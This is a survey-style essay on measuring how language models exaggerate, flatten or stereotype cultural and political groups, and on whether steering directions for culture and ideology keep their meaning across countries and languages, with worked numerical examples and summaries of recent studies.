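Suppose a survey asks two groups whether children should learn obedience. A researcher has a model answer 100 times as a member of each group, and also asks outsiders to guess each group's answers. The numbers are invented:

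| Share who say yes | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own answers | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Model's portrayals | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| Outsiders' guesses | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The first sign is exaggeration. The model's gap divided by the real one is 80/25 = 3.2, where 1 would be correct.

The second is that the portrayals show less variety within each group than the survey does. Two randomly chosen members of group A disagree 42% of the time in the survey (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) but 9.5% of the time in the portrayals. For group B, the figure falls from 49.5% to 25.5%.

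With yes/no questions, these two signs often occur together, because pushing the share of a group that answers yes toward 0 or 100% also reduces disagreement within the group. On longer scales, one can occur without the other. If two groups average 6 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and a model gives every member of the first group a 6 and every member of the second a 5, the exaggeration is exactly 1, because the gap between the averages matches the real one, but there is no variety left within either group.

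The third test is whether the portrayals are closer to outsiders' descriptions of the group than to its members' answers. The portrayals differ from the members' answers by 25 and 30 points, but from the outsiders' guesses by only 5 points each. This test works only where outsiders are wrong, because otherwise both comparisons give the same result.

The way researchers question a model can exaggerate the gap between groups. A model that had learned the true shares but always gave the most likely answer would answer yes for every member of group A and no for every member of group B. The measured gap would be 100 points, an exaggeration of 4. Researchers should therefore sample many answers or ask for probabilities.

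For a direction, the researcher can compare the projection scores of essays written by group members with those of the model's portrayals of them. If the groups' averages are 0.5 apart in the essays and 1.6 apart in the portrayals, the model again exaggerates the difference by a factor of 3.2. The units cancel, and so does any difference in style between essays and portrayals that shifts both groups' scores equally. But the ratio means little if equal distances along the direction don't represent equal differences in opinion.

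### Exaggeration in simulated surveys

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and had them answer 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The gaps between groups were two to four times as large in the models' answers as in the respondents'. In up to 41% of the comparisons on the World Values Survey, a model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the respondents' gap was 10 or less.

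The main measure is η², the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. In the worked example, with equal-sized groups, η² is 6% for the survey and 65% for the portrayals. Some of the real results showed a similar gap. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' answers about gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

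These are extreme cases. For the median combination of question and group, η² was usually only 3 to 14 percentage points higher in the models. η² also rises when answers vary too little within each group, even if the gap between groups is correct, so the gap ratio is better evidence of exaggeration. η² was also too high when the researchers asked for probabilities, so asking for single answers wasn't the only cause. The more capable models did no better than the smallest one.

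Other simulations don't all err in this direction. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated answers resembled real ones on average but were more partisan within subgroups. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), some models separated Democrats from Republicans more than a survey did, while others mainly underestimated how much contact people had with Republicans. Researchers therefore need to measure exaggeration for each model and group rather than apply a standard correction.

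### Members' words and outsiders' imitations

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested the third sign directly. They recruited 3,200 Americans and compared three kinds of answers for 16 demographic identities: members speaking for themselves, non-members imitating them, and models told to speak from the group's perspective. They collected 100 free-text responses per question from each source and removed explicit identity words such as "woman" before comparing them.

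They used six measures to test whether four models from 2023 answered more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. For one measure, they converted every answer into an embedding and checked whether each model answer was nearer to the closest member's answer or the closest imitation. The table shows how often a model was significantly closer to the outsiders, for the groups where this stood out.

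| Identity given to the model | "What is it like to be…?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | – | 26 of 48 |

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to picture blindness might well say this. White people may be on the list for a different reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention their own race, so text that does mention it comes disproportionately from others. On more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the models' answers were not noticeably closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members.

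The models' answers were less varied than real participants' answers in almost every case. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five answer categories. Models speaking as non-binary people often described having their pronouns ignored, while real participants also mentioned disagreement about who counts as non-binary, and one used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as the participants' before its text became incoherent.

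Wang and colleagues attribute the lost variety to training that rewards likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. If 70% of the continuations of a sentence say "yes" and 30% say "no", the standard training loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and sampling from that model would reproduce the mixture. The variety could instead be missing from the text that names the group, or later training could have removed it. The measurements are valid either way, but the cause affects whether newer models will have the same problem.

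Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought models' answers for Black men and women closer to the answers group members gave, though Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. This fits the idea that labels tend to appear in text about a group and names in text by its members. Researchers could test a cultural direction the same way, by building one set of portrayals from group labels and another from names. If the gap between groups was smaller with names, the labels had probably introduced part of a stereotype. Names also suggest age and class, so researchers would need several names for each group.

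### Ideology or the speech of party politicians

Politicians are real members of their parties, so a direction computed from their words doesn't depend on outsiders' descriptions. But they are a small and atypical part of the membership. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Wendy Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023 to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18, a trained probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945 (0.935 with cross-validation), while the difference of means reached only 0.715.

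Tam takes the gap between the probe and the difference of means as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But the probe also scores tweets along a single line, so the gap doesn't establish this. The difference of means could be less accurate because it also picks up variation unrelated to party, such as topic. Its score of 0.715 may be more relevant to cultural directions, because researchers usually compute those as differences of means.

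Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction on 150 prompts, and some answers reversed. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a description of a "more equitable and effective" system when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. The rightward version also included a quotation attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks that Tam could not trace. Other outputs contained invented statements by politicians, doctors and commentators, usually ones whose politics roughly matched the steering.

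The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but several outputs look more like imitations of party speech than changes in ideology. When Tam steered the model on "Repealing Obamacare would", both the leftward and rightward outputs opposed repeal. The leftward one quoted the Democrat Harry Reid, and the rightward one cited medical associations. On "Packing the Supreme Court would be", leftward steering made the model attribute a warning about a "grave threat" to democracy to Barack Obama, although that position was closer to the Republicans' and support for expanding the court came mainly from Democrats.

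Some prompts had no political content. When asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. This could reflect real differences in where party supporters live, or a stereotype of their lifestyles. Steering barely changed the model's answers to Tam's prompts asking for advice about cars and home energy.

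Tam also broke the direction down into narrower features. Five of the ten features with the largest weights each responded almost only to one party's tweets and read like talking points. A Democratic one responded to tweets about voting rights, and a Republican one responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy. Parties attack the administration when they are in opposition, and the tweets cover both the Trump and Biden presidencies. A researcher could check whether the direction partly measures being out of power by training it on tweets from one presidency and testing it on tweets from the other.

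Tam chose tweets over voting records because votes don't show how partisans talk, and acknowledges that whatever separates the two parties' tweets defines the direction. The most defensible name for the direction is therefore something like "resemblance to the tweets of Republican rather than Democratic members of Congress". It may still correlate with ideology among ordinary people. Researchers could test this by scoring writing by voters who have also answered a survey, then comparing the scores with the answers within each party. If the direction measures the speech of party elites, the scores should track how closely people follow politics and repeat their party's phrases. They should match the survey answers poorly for voters who combine, say, conservative views on marriage with left-wing views on welfare, which is common among people who don't pay close attention to politics.

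### Cultures that merge inside a model

A stereotype can also make groups look too similar. In an example from *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered "chess" when asked about a popular pastime for retired men in Azerbaijan. That answer fits a general picture of post-Soviet countries better than it fits Azerbaijan.

To look for this inside three open models, they asked questions about everyday life in 14 countries and combined the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in each answer. They inserted the result into a second prompt, which asked the model to list related cultural knowledge, then filtered out irrelevant items to get a weighted list for each country. Their cultural flattening score for one country toward another is the share of the first country's list that also appears on the second's, excluding items that appear on every country's list.

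The score differs by direction. Suppose Ethiopia's list has 4 equally weighted items and the US list has 12, with 3 in common. Ethiopia's score toward the US is 0.75, while the US score toward Ethiopia is 0.25. Yu and colleagues interpret such one-way overlap as a sign that models may have learned less-documented cultures through dominant ones, but in this example the asymmetry comes entirely from the lengths of the lists. In their results, other countries overlapped most often with the United States, China and Iran, and Western dominance is hard to use as an explanation for Iran. Some overlap is also accurate, since neighbouring countries share foods and customs.

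The lists do seem to contain relevant knowledge. Adding them to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 55% on one set of cultural questions, but lowered it from 71% to 65% on another. On multiple-choice questions, the models picked a wrong answer from a country with a well-documented language only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than each of the other wrong answers. When they made mistakes, the models put clearly more internal attention on such answers, so the bias looked larger inside the models than in their output.

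*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) traced knowledge of mythology in 18 open models and found a different problem. The models had cultural knowledge in their hidden states but suppressed it when answering. The paper notes that a single model could have both problems.

A model can also merge similar groups while exaggerating the differences between dissimilar ones. Suppose two countries in one region score 70% and 60% on a traditional value, and two in another region score 45% and 35%. A model that portrays them as 90%, 90%, 20% and 20% erases the differences within each region and widens the gap between regional averages from 25 to 70 points. The exaggeration ratio would be 2.8 between regions and 0 within them, so researchers should calculate it for neighbouring groups as well as distant ones.

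### Steered stories and the "universal" culture vector

The best evidence that a direction can avoid stereotypes comes from Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They asked models questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had one American answer and one local answer from a country where people speak one of the other four languages. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" made the models choose the local answer much more often than asking in the local language did. But the added sentence also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

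They computed the difference between Gemma 2 9B's mean activations on questions with and without this sentence, then used it to steer the model as it wrote stories. They used 24 story prompts, such as one about a boy and his kite. GPT-4o then compared pairs of stories and chose which was more stereotyped and which was more faithful to the culture. The numbers below are the shares of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose each kind of story.

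| Culture | More stereotyped: prompted | More stereotyped: steered | More faithful: prompted | More faithful: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| France | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Russia | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Turkey | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| United States | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Steered stories were less stereotyped than prompted ones for every culture except France, and more faithful for every culture except Turkey. Most of the differences are small compared with their margins of error, which are about 0.06 to 0.10. The clearest are the drop in stereotyping for the United States and the rise in faithfulness for Bangladesh. Steered stories were also more varied in all five languages.

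The steered stories may be less stereotyped partly because steering adds less culture. On the two-option questions, steering produced the local answer 67 to 78% of the time, while the added sentence produced it 86 to 91% of the time. Stories with neither intervention were almost never judged the more stereotyped, presumably because they had little cultural content. A fairer comparison would adjust the steering strength and the prompt's wording until both methods gave the local answer equally often. But weak steering can't explain the higher faithfulness for Bangladesh.

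Another limitation is that GPT-4o was the judge, and its judgments may reflect the outsiders' picture of these cultures. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned, and some of their sample outputs show why it would help. When asked in English for a traditional dance, the model described the dabke of the Levant with the Turkish vector added, and Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in India, with the Bangladeshi one. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a vector can point to a region instead of a country.

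The researchers also tested a "universal" culture vector, which should move a model toward whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. For each culture, they averaged the vectors of the other four and tested the result on the one they had left out. It raised the share of local answers for all five cultures. But one of the two options was always American, so they worried that the vector might just mean "not American". They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture:

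| Share of local answers | No steering | Universal vector | Culture's own vector | "I live in…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

The universal vector still helped, but for the first four cultures it may only have steered the model away from American answers. Suppose that without steering the model chose the American option for 35% of the Turkish questions. A vector that only eliminated this option, and divided its 35% among the other options in proportion to their original shares, would raise the share of Turkish answers from 28.5% to 28.5/0.65 ≈ 43.8%. The observed share is 44.1%.

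The American row is better evidence. The vector there was an average of the four non-American vectors, yet adding it made American answers to English questions more common. A vector that meant "not American" should have made them less common. But in the two-option version, subtracting the universal vector gave the best results for the United States, as we would expect if it meant "not American". So the vector probably combines a general tendency to give local answers with a tendency to avoid American ones. Counting which wrong answers disappear under steering would help separate the two, because a vector that means "local" should reduce all the foreign options, including the non-American ones.

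Most of these questions are about names, cities, food and customs, where a local answer can be correct. But members of a culture disagree about values, and a model that always gave the "Turkish" answer about obedience or religion would be wrong about a large share of Turks. Researchers could test for this by asking steered models the survey questions many times. They could then compare the differences between countries, and the variation within each country, with those in people's own answers.

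## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across countries and languages

Comparing countries along a direction makes sense only if the direction means the same thing in each country. A researcher who computes a "traditional versus progressive" direction from English texts and then uses it to score Turkish texts is assuming that it does. High accuracy on the Turkish texts doesn't establish that this assumption is true.

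The model that survey researchers use to check measurement invariance, with an intercept a and a slope b, also works for a direction:

score = a + b × position

Here the position is how traditional a text really is, from −4 (most progressive) to 4 (most traditional). Suppose a = 0 and b = 1 for English texts, while a = 1 and b = 0.5 for Turkish ones:

| Position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
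| English score | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Turkish score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The direction ranks the texts perfectly in both languages, so the AUROC is 1 in each. But a text that scores 0 is moderate in English and fairly progressive in Turkish. A researcher who applied the English midpoint to Turkish would classify a moderate Turkish text as traditional, and would also see Turkish opinion as half as divided as it is.

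A claim that a direction "transfers" can therefore mean several things:

| Level of success | What must hold in the new setting | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Traditional texts tend to score higher | Detecting some signal |
| Same ordering | Scores rank texts as informed local readers would | Ranking texts within that setting |
| Comparable scores | a and b also match the original setting | Comparing averages between settings |

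For steering, the lowest level means that a push moves answers the intended way, and the highest level means that equal pushes move answers by the same amount.

Researchers can test comparability more directly with texts than with people, because they can translate a text but can't ensure that two people have the same level of a trait. They can plot each translation's score against the original's. In the example, the points would fall on a line with intercept 1 and slope 0.5. The test requires translations that preserve the position each text takes. Random error in the English scores also makes the line look flatter than it is. The test covers only translated texts, and Turkish writers may argue about different things than those texts do.

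Part of the shift between languages follows from arithmetic. Let d be the average difference between the hidden states of English texts and those of their translations. The English texts score higher on average by (d · v)/‖v‖. If d has length 20 and its cosine with v is only 0.1, the shift is 2, which is large when the pole averages are 5 apart. Adding 2 to every Turkish score would correct the average. Centring each country's newspapers on their own average instead would also erase any real difference between the countries.

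### Congress and the European Parliament

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) extended Kim and colleagues' work on American legislators to the European Parliament. The probes again predicted each politician's left–right position from the output of a single attention head. The actual positions came from the recorded votes of 695 members from 15 countries, who served between 1999 and 2004. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual positions for the best head in each model.

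| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US names in a spelling task | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

For the last row, Nourji asked the models to reverse the letters of American legislators' names, a task unrelated to politics. The probes still predicted the legislators' votes, and did so better than they predicted Europeans' votes from a political prompt. Much of what the probes detect therefore seems to come from the name itself.

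The age of the data doesn't explain the weaker European results, since the probes did well on Congresses from the same years. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament may appear less often in English training text, that much of the text about them is in other languages, or that the European left–right dimension differs from the American one. The American task may also be easier. In a two-party system, party alone can give correlations this high, while in Europe a model has to place dozens of parties. If obscurity is the main cause, the probes should do clearly better on well-known members, which would be easy to check.

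Heads that predicted votes well in one legislature tended to do so in the other. Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted votes in the 2019–2021 Congress and in the European Parliament, and the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Both correlated less strongly with the ranking from the spelling task, at 0.48 to 0.62, so familiarity with names doesn't fully explain the overlap.

Two legislatures can share heads without sharing a direction. Each head outputs a list of numbers. If American ideology depended on the first number and European ideology on the second, the head could rank at the top for both legislatures even though the two directions were perpendicular. Nourji decoded ideology better than chance in a new legislature, but fitted a separate probe for each one. Nourji did not apply the American direction to European politicians, so the study doesn't test whether a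 direction keeps its meaning in a new legislature.

Kim and colleagues tested an American direction on foreign parties. It gave roughly the same ordering in four English-speaking countries and did worse than chance in some others.

Neither study could have shown that scores are comparable across countries. American and European legislators don't vote on the same bills, so their voting scales have no common zero or unit. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used expert ratings as an outside reference. The experts rated parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain on an economic and a cultural axis, and the study predicted those ratings from the parties' votes. The votes explained 81 to 97% of the variance in the ratings. Language models' votes on the same motions could then be used to place the models on the same two axes. A researcher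 could calibrate a direction against such ratings too, although experts in different countries may use the rating scale differently.

### Chinese social values in six languages

Nourji's prompts were all in English. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, changed the language and kept the content fixed. They studied 12 values:

- **National:** prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
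- **Social:** freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- **Personal:** patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness

Xu and colleagues describe these values as rooted in traditional Chinese culture. The list is also the Chinese government's official "core socialist values", so Chinese people would not necessarily name the same values if asked.

A DeepSeek model wrote 19,200 dilemmas in Chinese on topics from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each offers one option that upholds a value and one that conflicts with it. Two reviewers kept 14,400 of them, and the researchers had these translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

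They computed a direction for each value as a difference of means. On held-out dilemmas, projection scores distinguished value-upholding options from the others with 84% accuracy on average. Accuracy ranged from 75 to 92% and was highest for friendliness and freedom. Steering raised agreement with the value-upholding options in all 16 combinations of four models and four languages. Directions computed from the Chinese dilemmas also raised agreement in five other languages.

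This transfer is better than chance, and it is useful evidence because the source language wasn't English. But Xu and colleagues did not report whether a direction ranks the same dilemmas similarly in two languages, or whether pushing the model equally far along it has the same effect in both.

What transferred may also have little to do with China. Many of the conflicting options represent plain wrongdoing, such as trading money for power (under justice) and racial superiority (under equality). A direction from selfish to decent conduct would separate most of these pairs and could work in any language. Mittal and colleagues' first set of directions had a similar problem. The cosines between the 12 directions would help show whether that happened here too.

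Without steering, the models' answers depended on the language of the question, much more for some models than for others. Mistral's average agreement score was 64 in Chinese, 80 in Japanese, 88 in English and 91 in Russian, while Qwen3's stayed between 89 and 94. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but damage wildlife habitats. The "freedom" option is to allow them, on the grounds that local governments should choose their own path. When asked to rate how much this resembled its own choice, from 0 to 4, Mistral answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

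Mistral's explanations also differed, putting wildlife first in Chinese and stressing autonomy and growth in Russian. This suggests that its position changed, not just its use of the scale. Xu and colleagues chose Mistral for this example because it was especially sensitive to language, so the case is probably extreme.

### English labels, other languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues tested whether labels in one language are enough to steer a model in other languages. They took 2,560 English texts, half liberal and half conservative, and computed a difference of means for each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B. While the model took the Political Compass Test, they steered the 256 heads that best separated the two groups. The test has 62 statements and two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian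 to authoritarian.

The English directions moved answers the intended way in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. They also made many answers unusable, for example because the model refused to choose. The table shows the average number of unusable answers out of 62 at a medium steering strength.

| | English | Turkish | Romanian | Slovenian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
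| Steered conservative | 0.0 | 0.1 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Steered liberal | 1.4 | 32.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 14.5 |

Steering in the same direction had different effects in different languages. Steering toward the liberal pole spoiled more than half the Turkish answers and few of the Romanian ones, while conservative steering did the reverse. The missing answers could also distort the political scores. The quiz's formula adds 0.38 to the economic score and 2.41 to the social score, so if missing answers count as zero, a model that answered nothing would be scored as mildly authoritarian. Some of the conservative shift in Romanian could therefore come from refusals. The study reached the lowest level, at which answers move the intended way, but its results are evidence against comparable effects across languages.

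Gurgurov and colleagues also compared seven unsteered models across 14 languages. English answers were usually among the most left-libertarian, and Turkish and Slovenian ones were often closer to the centre. On the social axis, 28 of the 91 pairs of languages differed significantly in the smaller Aya model and 53 in the larger one. Nearly all the larger model's languages clustered tightly, and even small differences become significant when answers vary little from one prompt to the next, so the higher count doesn't mean that the differences were larger.

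Language can also change how models rank against one another. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the same quiz to five models in English, Spanish and French. Compared with English, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed, depending on the language and axis. These are the economic scores, where lower means further left:

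| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −7.43 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −6.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −0.87 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.18 |

Qwen's score barely changed, but it went from furthest left to second from the right because the other models' scores shifted. If switching to French had changed every model's score by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same, so no single correction for French can make these scores comparable. Some reversals mean little because the models were nearly tied.

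Bad translations don't explain the pattern. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues had the English quiz translated again by machine, 12 of the 13 shifts that had been robust to the choice of questions stayed robust and kept the same sign.

Studies with other designs have found more stability. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the scores were not comparable, but models assigned different political personas usually kept their order. Personas such as "libertarian left" are far apart, though, so their order is much less likely to change than that of five models that all lean left. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found almost no differences between languages, even after the researchers had trained the models on political views in English only. Scores thus seem to be comparable only for some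 questions, models and languages, so researchers need to check each time.

### Transferring from English and giving local answers

Some differences between languages are desirable. The share of the human body that is water is the same everywhere, but the right emergency number depends on where the person lives. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested both kinds of question on the 48-layer model Gemma 3 12B in six languages other than English. Training methods that bring the languages' hidden states closer together improved answers to universal questions but worsened answers to local ones. One method raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the universal questions and lowered it by 3.4 on the local ones.

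They then computed two directions. The English-transfer direction is the average difference between hidden states for the same questions in English and in another language, much like d in the earlier calculation. The localisation direction, adapted from Veselovsky and colleagues, is the average difference between hidden states for questions with and without a phrase such as "in Greece".

In the shallower layers the two directions were nearly parallel or nearly opposite (the measure doesn't distinguish the two), and around layer 28 they were nearly perpendicular. English-transfer steering worked best at layer 20 and localisation steering at layer 28. In a model trained on translated instructions, localisation steering at layer 20 raised accuracy on local questions from 46.9 to 48.1% and slightly lowered it on universal ones. At layer 28 it left accuracy on universal questions almost unchanged,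 moving it from 59.7 to 59.8%.

This suggests that pushing toward English and pushing toward local knowledge interfere with each other more in the model's middle layers than in its later ones. The angle alone is weak evidence, because unrelated or noisy directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The steering results are better evidence, though the effects are small.

The finding means that a cultural direction from a middle layer could include a fair amount of the difference between English and other languages, which would shift scores between languages. Researchers should therefore measure that shift at each layer they use. On average across languages, both of these directions moved accuracy the intended way, which is better than chance. Han, Agrawal and Briakou did not use them to rank or score texts, so the study provides no evidence about the higher levels.

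### A common concept or English framing

A direction may transfer between languages for two main reasons. The model may use one representation of tradition in every language. Or it may have learned the distinction mainly from English text and apply it to text in other languages. An English-derived direction would then work in Turkish because the model treats Turkish politics much like American politics.

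When a direction taken from one language works in another, this seems to be evidence that the languages share a concept. The Chinese values are one example, and *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports others. Its directions for features such as metaphor and irony increased the intended type of figurative language in 23 of 24 averages across models and languages. In the paper's examples, directions from German, Spanish, Chinese and Italian worked on English text. Directions from Bengali were effective in other languages, even for models that responded little when steered in Bengali.

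But this evidence doesn't rule out English framing. If a model maps Chinese text onto an English-based distinction, a direction computed from Chinese texts will recover that distinction and work in English too. Irony is also less contested than progressiveness. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that models' answers were less consistent across languages on culturally sensitive subjects than on science and technology.

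Several results are more consistent with English framing. Kim and colleagues' American direction worked best in English-speaking countries. In the study by Han, Agrawal and Briakou, bringing the languages closer together made the model choose American or British answers to non-English questions more often. Even for sentiment, a much simpler attribute than culture, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, for languages with less training data, word lists in several languages gave better directions than an English list.

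Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* that political directions aren't comparable across languages until researchers align them. Their method rotates each language's hidden states to fit the English ones as closely as possible, then steers along one shared direction. This made political scores more similar across languages. A rotation preserves distances, so it can correct a direction that points a different way in Turkish, but it can't correct for Turkish texts being less spread out along that direction. The method also makes English the standard, which Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge may introduce an English-centred bias. The alignment itself produces some of the agreement between languages, so that agreement can't count as evidence of a common concept.

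A better test would use texts written independently in each language and ranked by local readers. Researchers would compute one direction from the English texts and another from the Turkish, then score both sets with both directions. The informative texts would be those that combine positions differently than American politics does, such as a Turkish editorial that defends strict secularism as part of the nation's heritage. An American-based direction might put the editorial near the middle because its secularism and patriotism cancel out, while Turkish readers might place it firmly on one side of a familiar debate.

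If the concept is common to both languages, the English-derived and Turkish-derived directions should each rank the other language's texts about as well as their own. If only the English-derived direction misplaces such editorials, the model represents the Turkish distinction, and the problem is the choice of examples. If both directions misplace them, even when the Turkish one is derived from plenty of examples, the English framing is probably in the model itself.

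## What steering along a cultural direction changes

A direction can predict labels well in several languages even if the model doesn't use it, so researchers usually test whether the model uses it by steering. *Line of Sight* (2025) gives the standard reasoning that a researcher who claims a model uses a direction has to show that moving along it changes the output.

A successful intervention shows that adding the vector affects the output, but not that the vector measures the category it is named after or that the model uses the vector when it isn't being steered.

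Suppose a model's hidden states have two numbers and its later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to a hidden state then changes the output in the same way, so a researcher can't use steering experiments on this model to decide which vector to use for scoring texts. The choice matters because the two vectors can rank texts differently. A text at (2, 0) scores higher than a text at (0, 1) along (1, 0), but lower along (1, 5).

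Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument for steering vectors in general in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. When α is small, adding αv to the hidden state changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to changes in the hidden state. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect, so behaviour alone can't identify v.

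The experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. Across two models and five traits, such as formality, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made a negligible difference. But the random vector had length 1, so if the steering vector was much longer, the sum pointed in almost the same direction. Vectors from two extraction methods, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, also had similar effects, but this would also happen if neither vector did much. Better evidence comes from the work on Schwartz's values, where vectors unrelated to the circle steered one model about as well as vectors that matched it.

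If steering with a "progressive" vector does nothing, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the category. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small neural network could recover five families of facts from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with accuracy above 0.7, while the paper's linear measure was zero. Difference-of-means steering fails in such cases even though the information is present.

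### Controls for a steering experiment

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any push of this size would have the effect | The vector may act through a neighbouring attribute |
| A vector for a nuisance or competing category, built the same way | The effect comes from something the two vectors share | Attributes that nobody tested |
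| Measures of related attributes | The push also changed other views | Changes outside those measures |
| Tests of general ability and fluency | The push damaged the model | Subtle changes in content |

A random vector is a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction of interest, so adding it barely moves the hidden state along that direction. Almost any vector computed from meaningful text should have a larger effect. A matched nuisance vector is a harder test. For "traditional", a researcher could compute a vector from the contrast between religious and secular vocabulary in texts about architecture, scale it to the length of the "traditional" vector, and check whether it changes answers about obedience just as much.

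Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, ran a test of this kind on two moral theories. Kantian ethics judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. They built a vector for each theory by contrasting an instruction to apply it with a neutral instruction, then had a language model score every answer for both theories from 0 to 1. Their measure of specificity is

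½ [(K_K − K_U) + (U_U − U_K)]

where the large letter is the theory the judge scored and the small letter is the vector the researchers added. Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.20 for both theories. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.50 and the utilitarian score to 0.45, and the utilitarian vector raises them to 0.48 and 0.47. Each vector looks like a success against the unsteered model, but the specificity is only 0.02.

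In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompting for one ethical theory raised its score and lowered the other's. Steering vectors for the two theories moved both scores alike, with differences of at most a few hundredths. At the stronger setting, the two vectors produced identical answers in about 5% to 33% of cases. The component that distinguished them accounted for only 5 to 8% of their squared length, which implies a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90. Most of the rest resembled a request to apply an unspecified ethical framework. The same method separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the problem depends on how much the two targets share.

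Contrasting traditional texts directly with progressive ones cancels whatever the two sets share. But when researchers use two cultural axes, the vectors for "secular-rational" and "self-expression" may still have much the same effect.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should not change: fluency and unrelated abilities, properties related to the target, and those related properties when the inputs change. An overall score can hide failures. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Off-target checks should also cover accuracy, since steering along a party direction made one model invent quotations.

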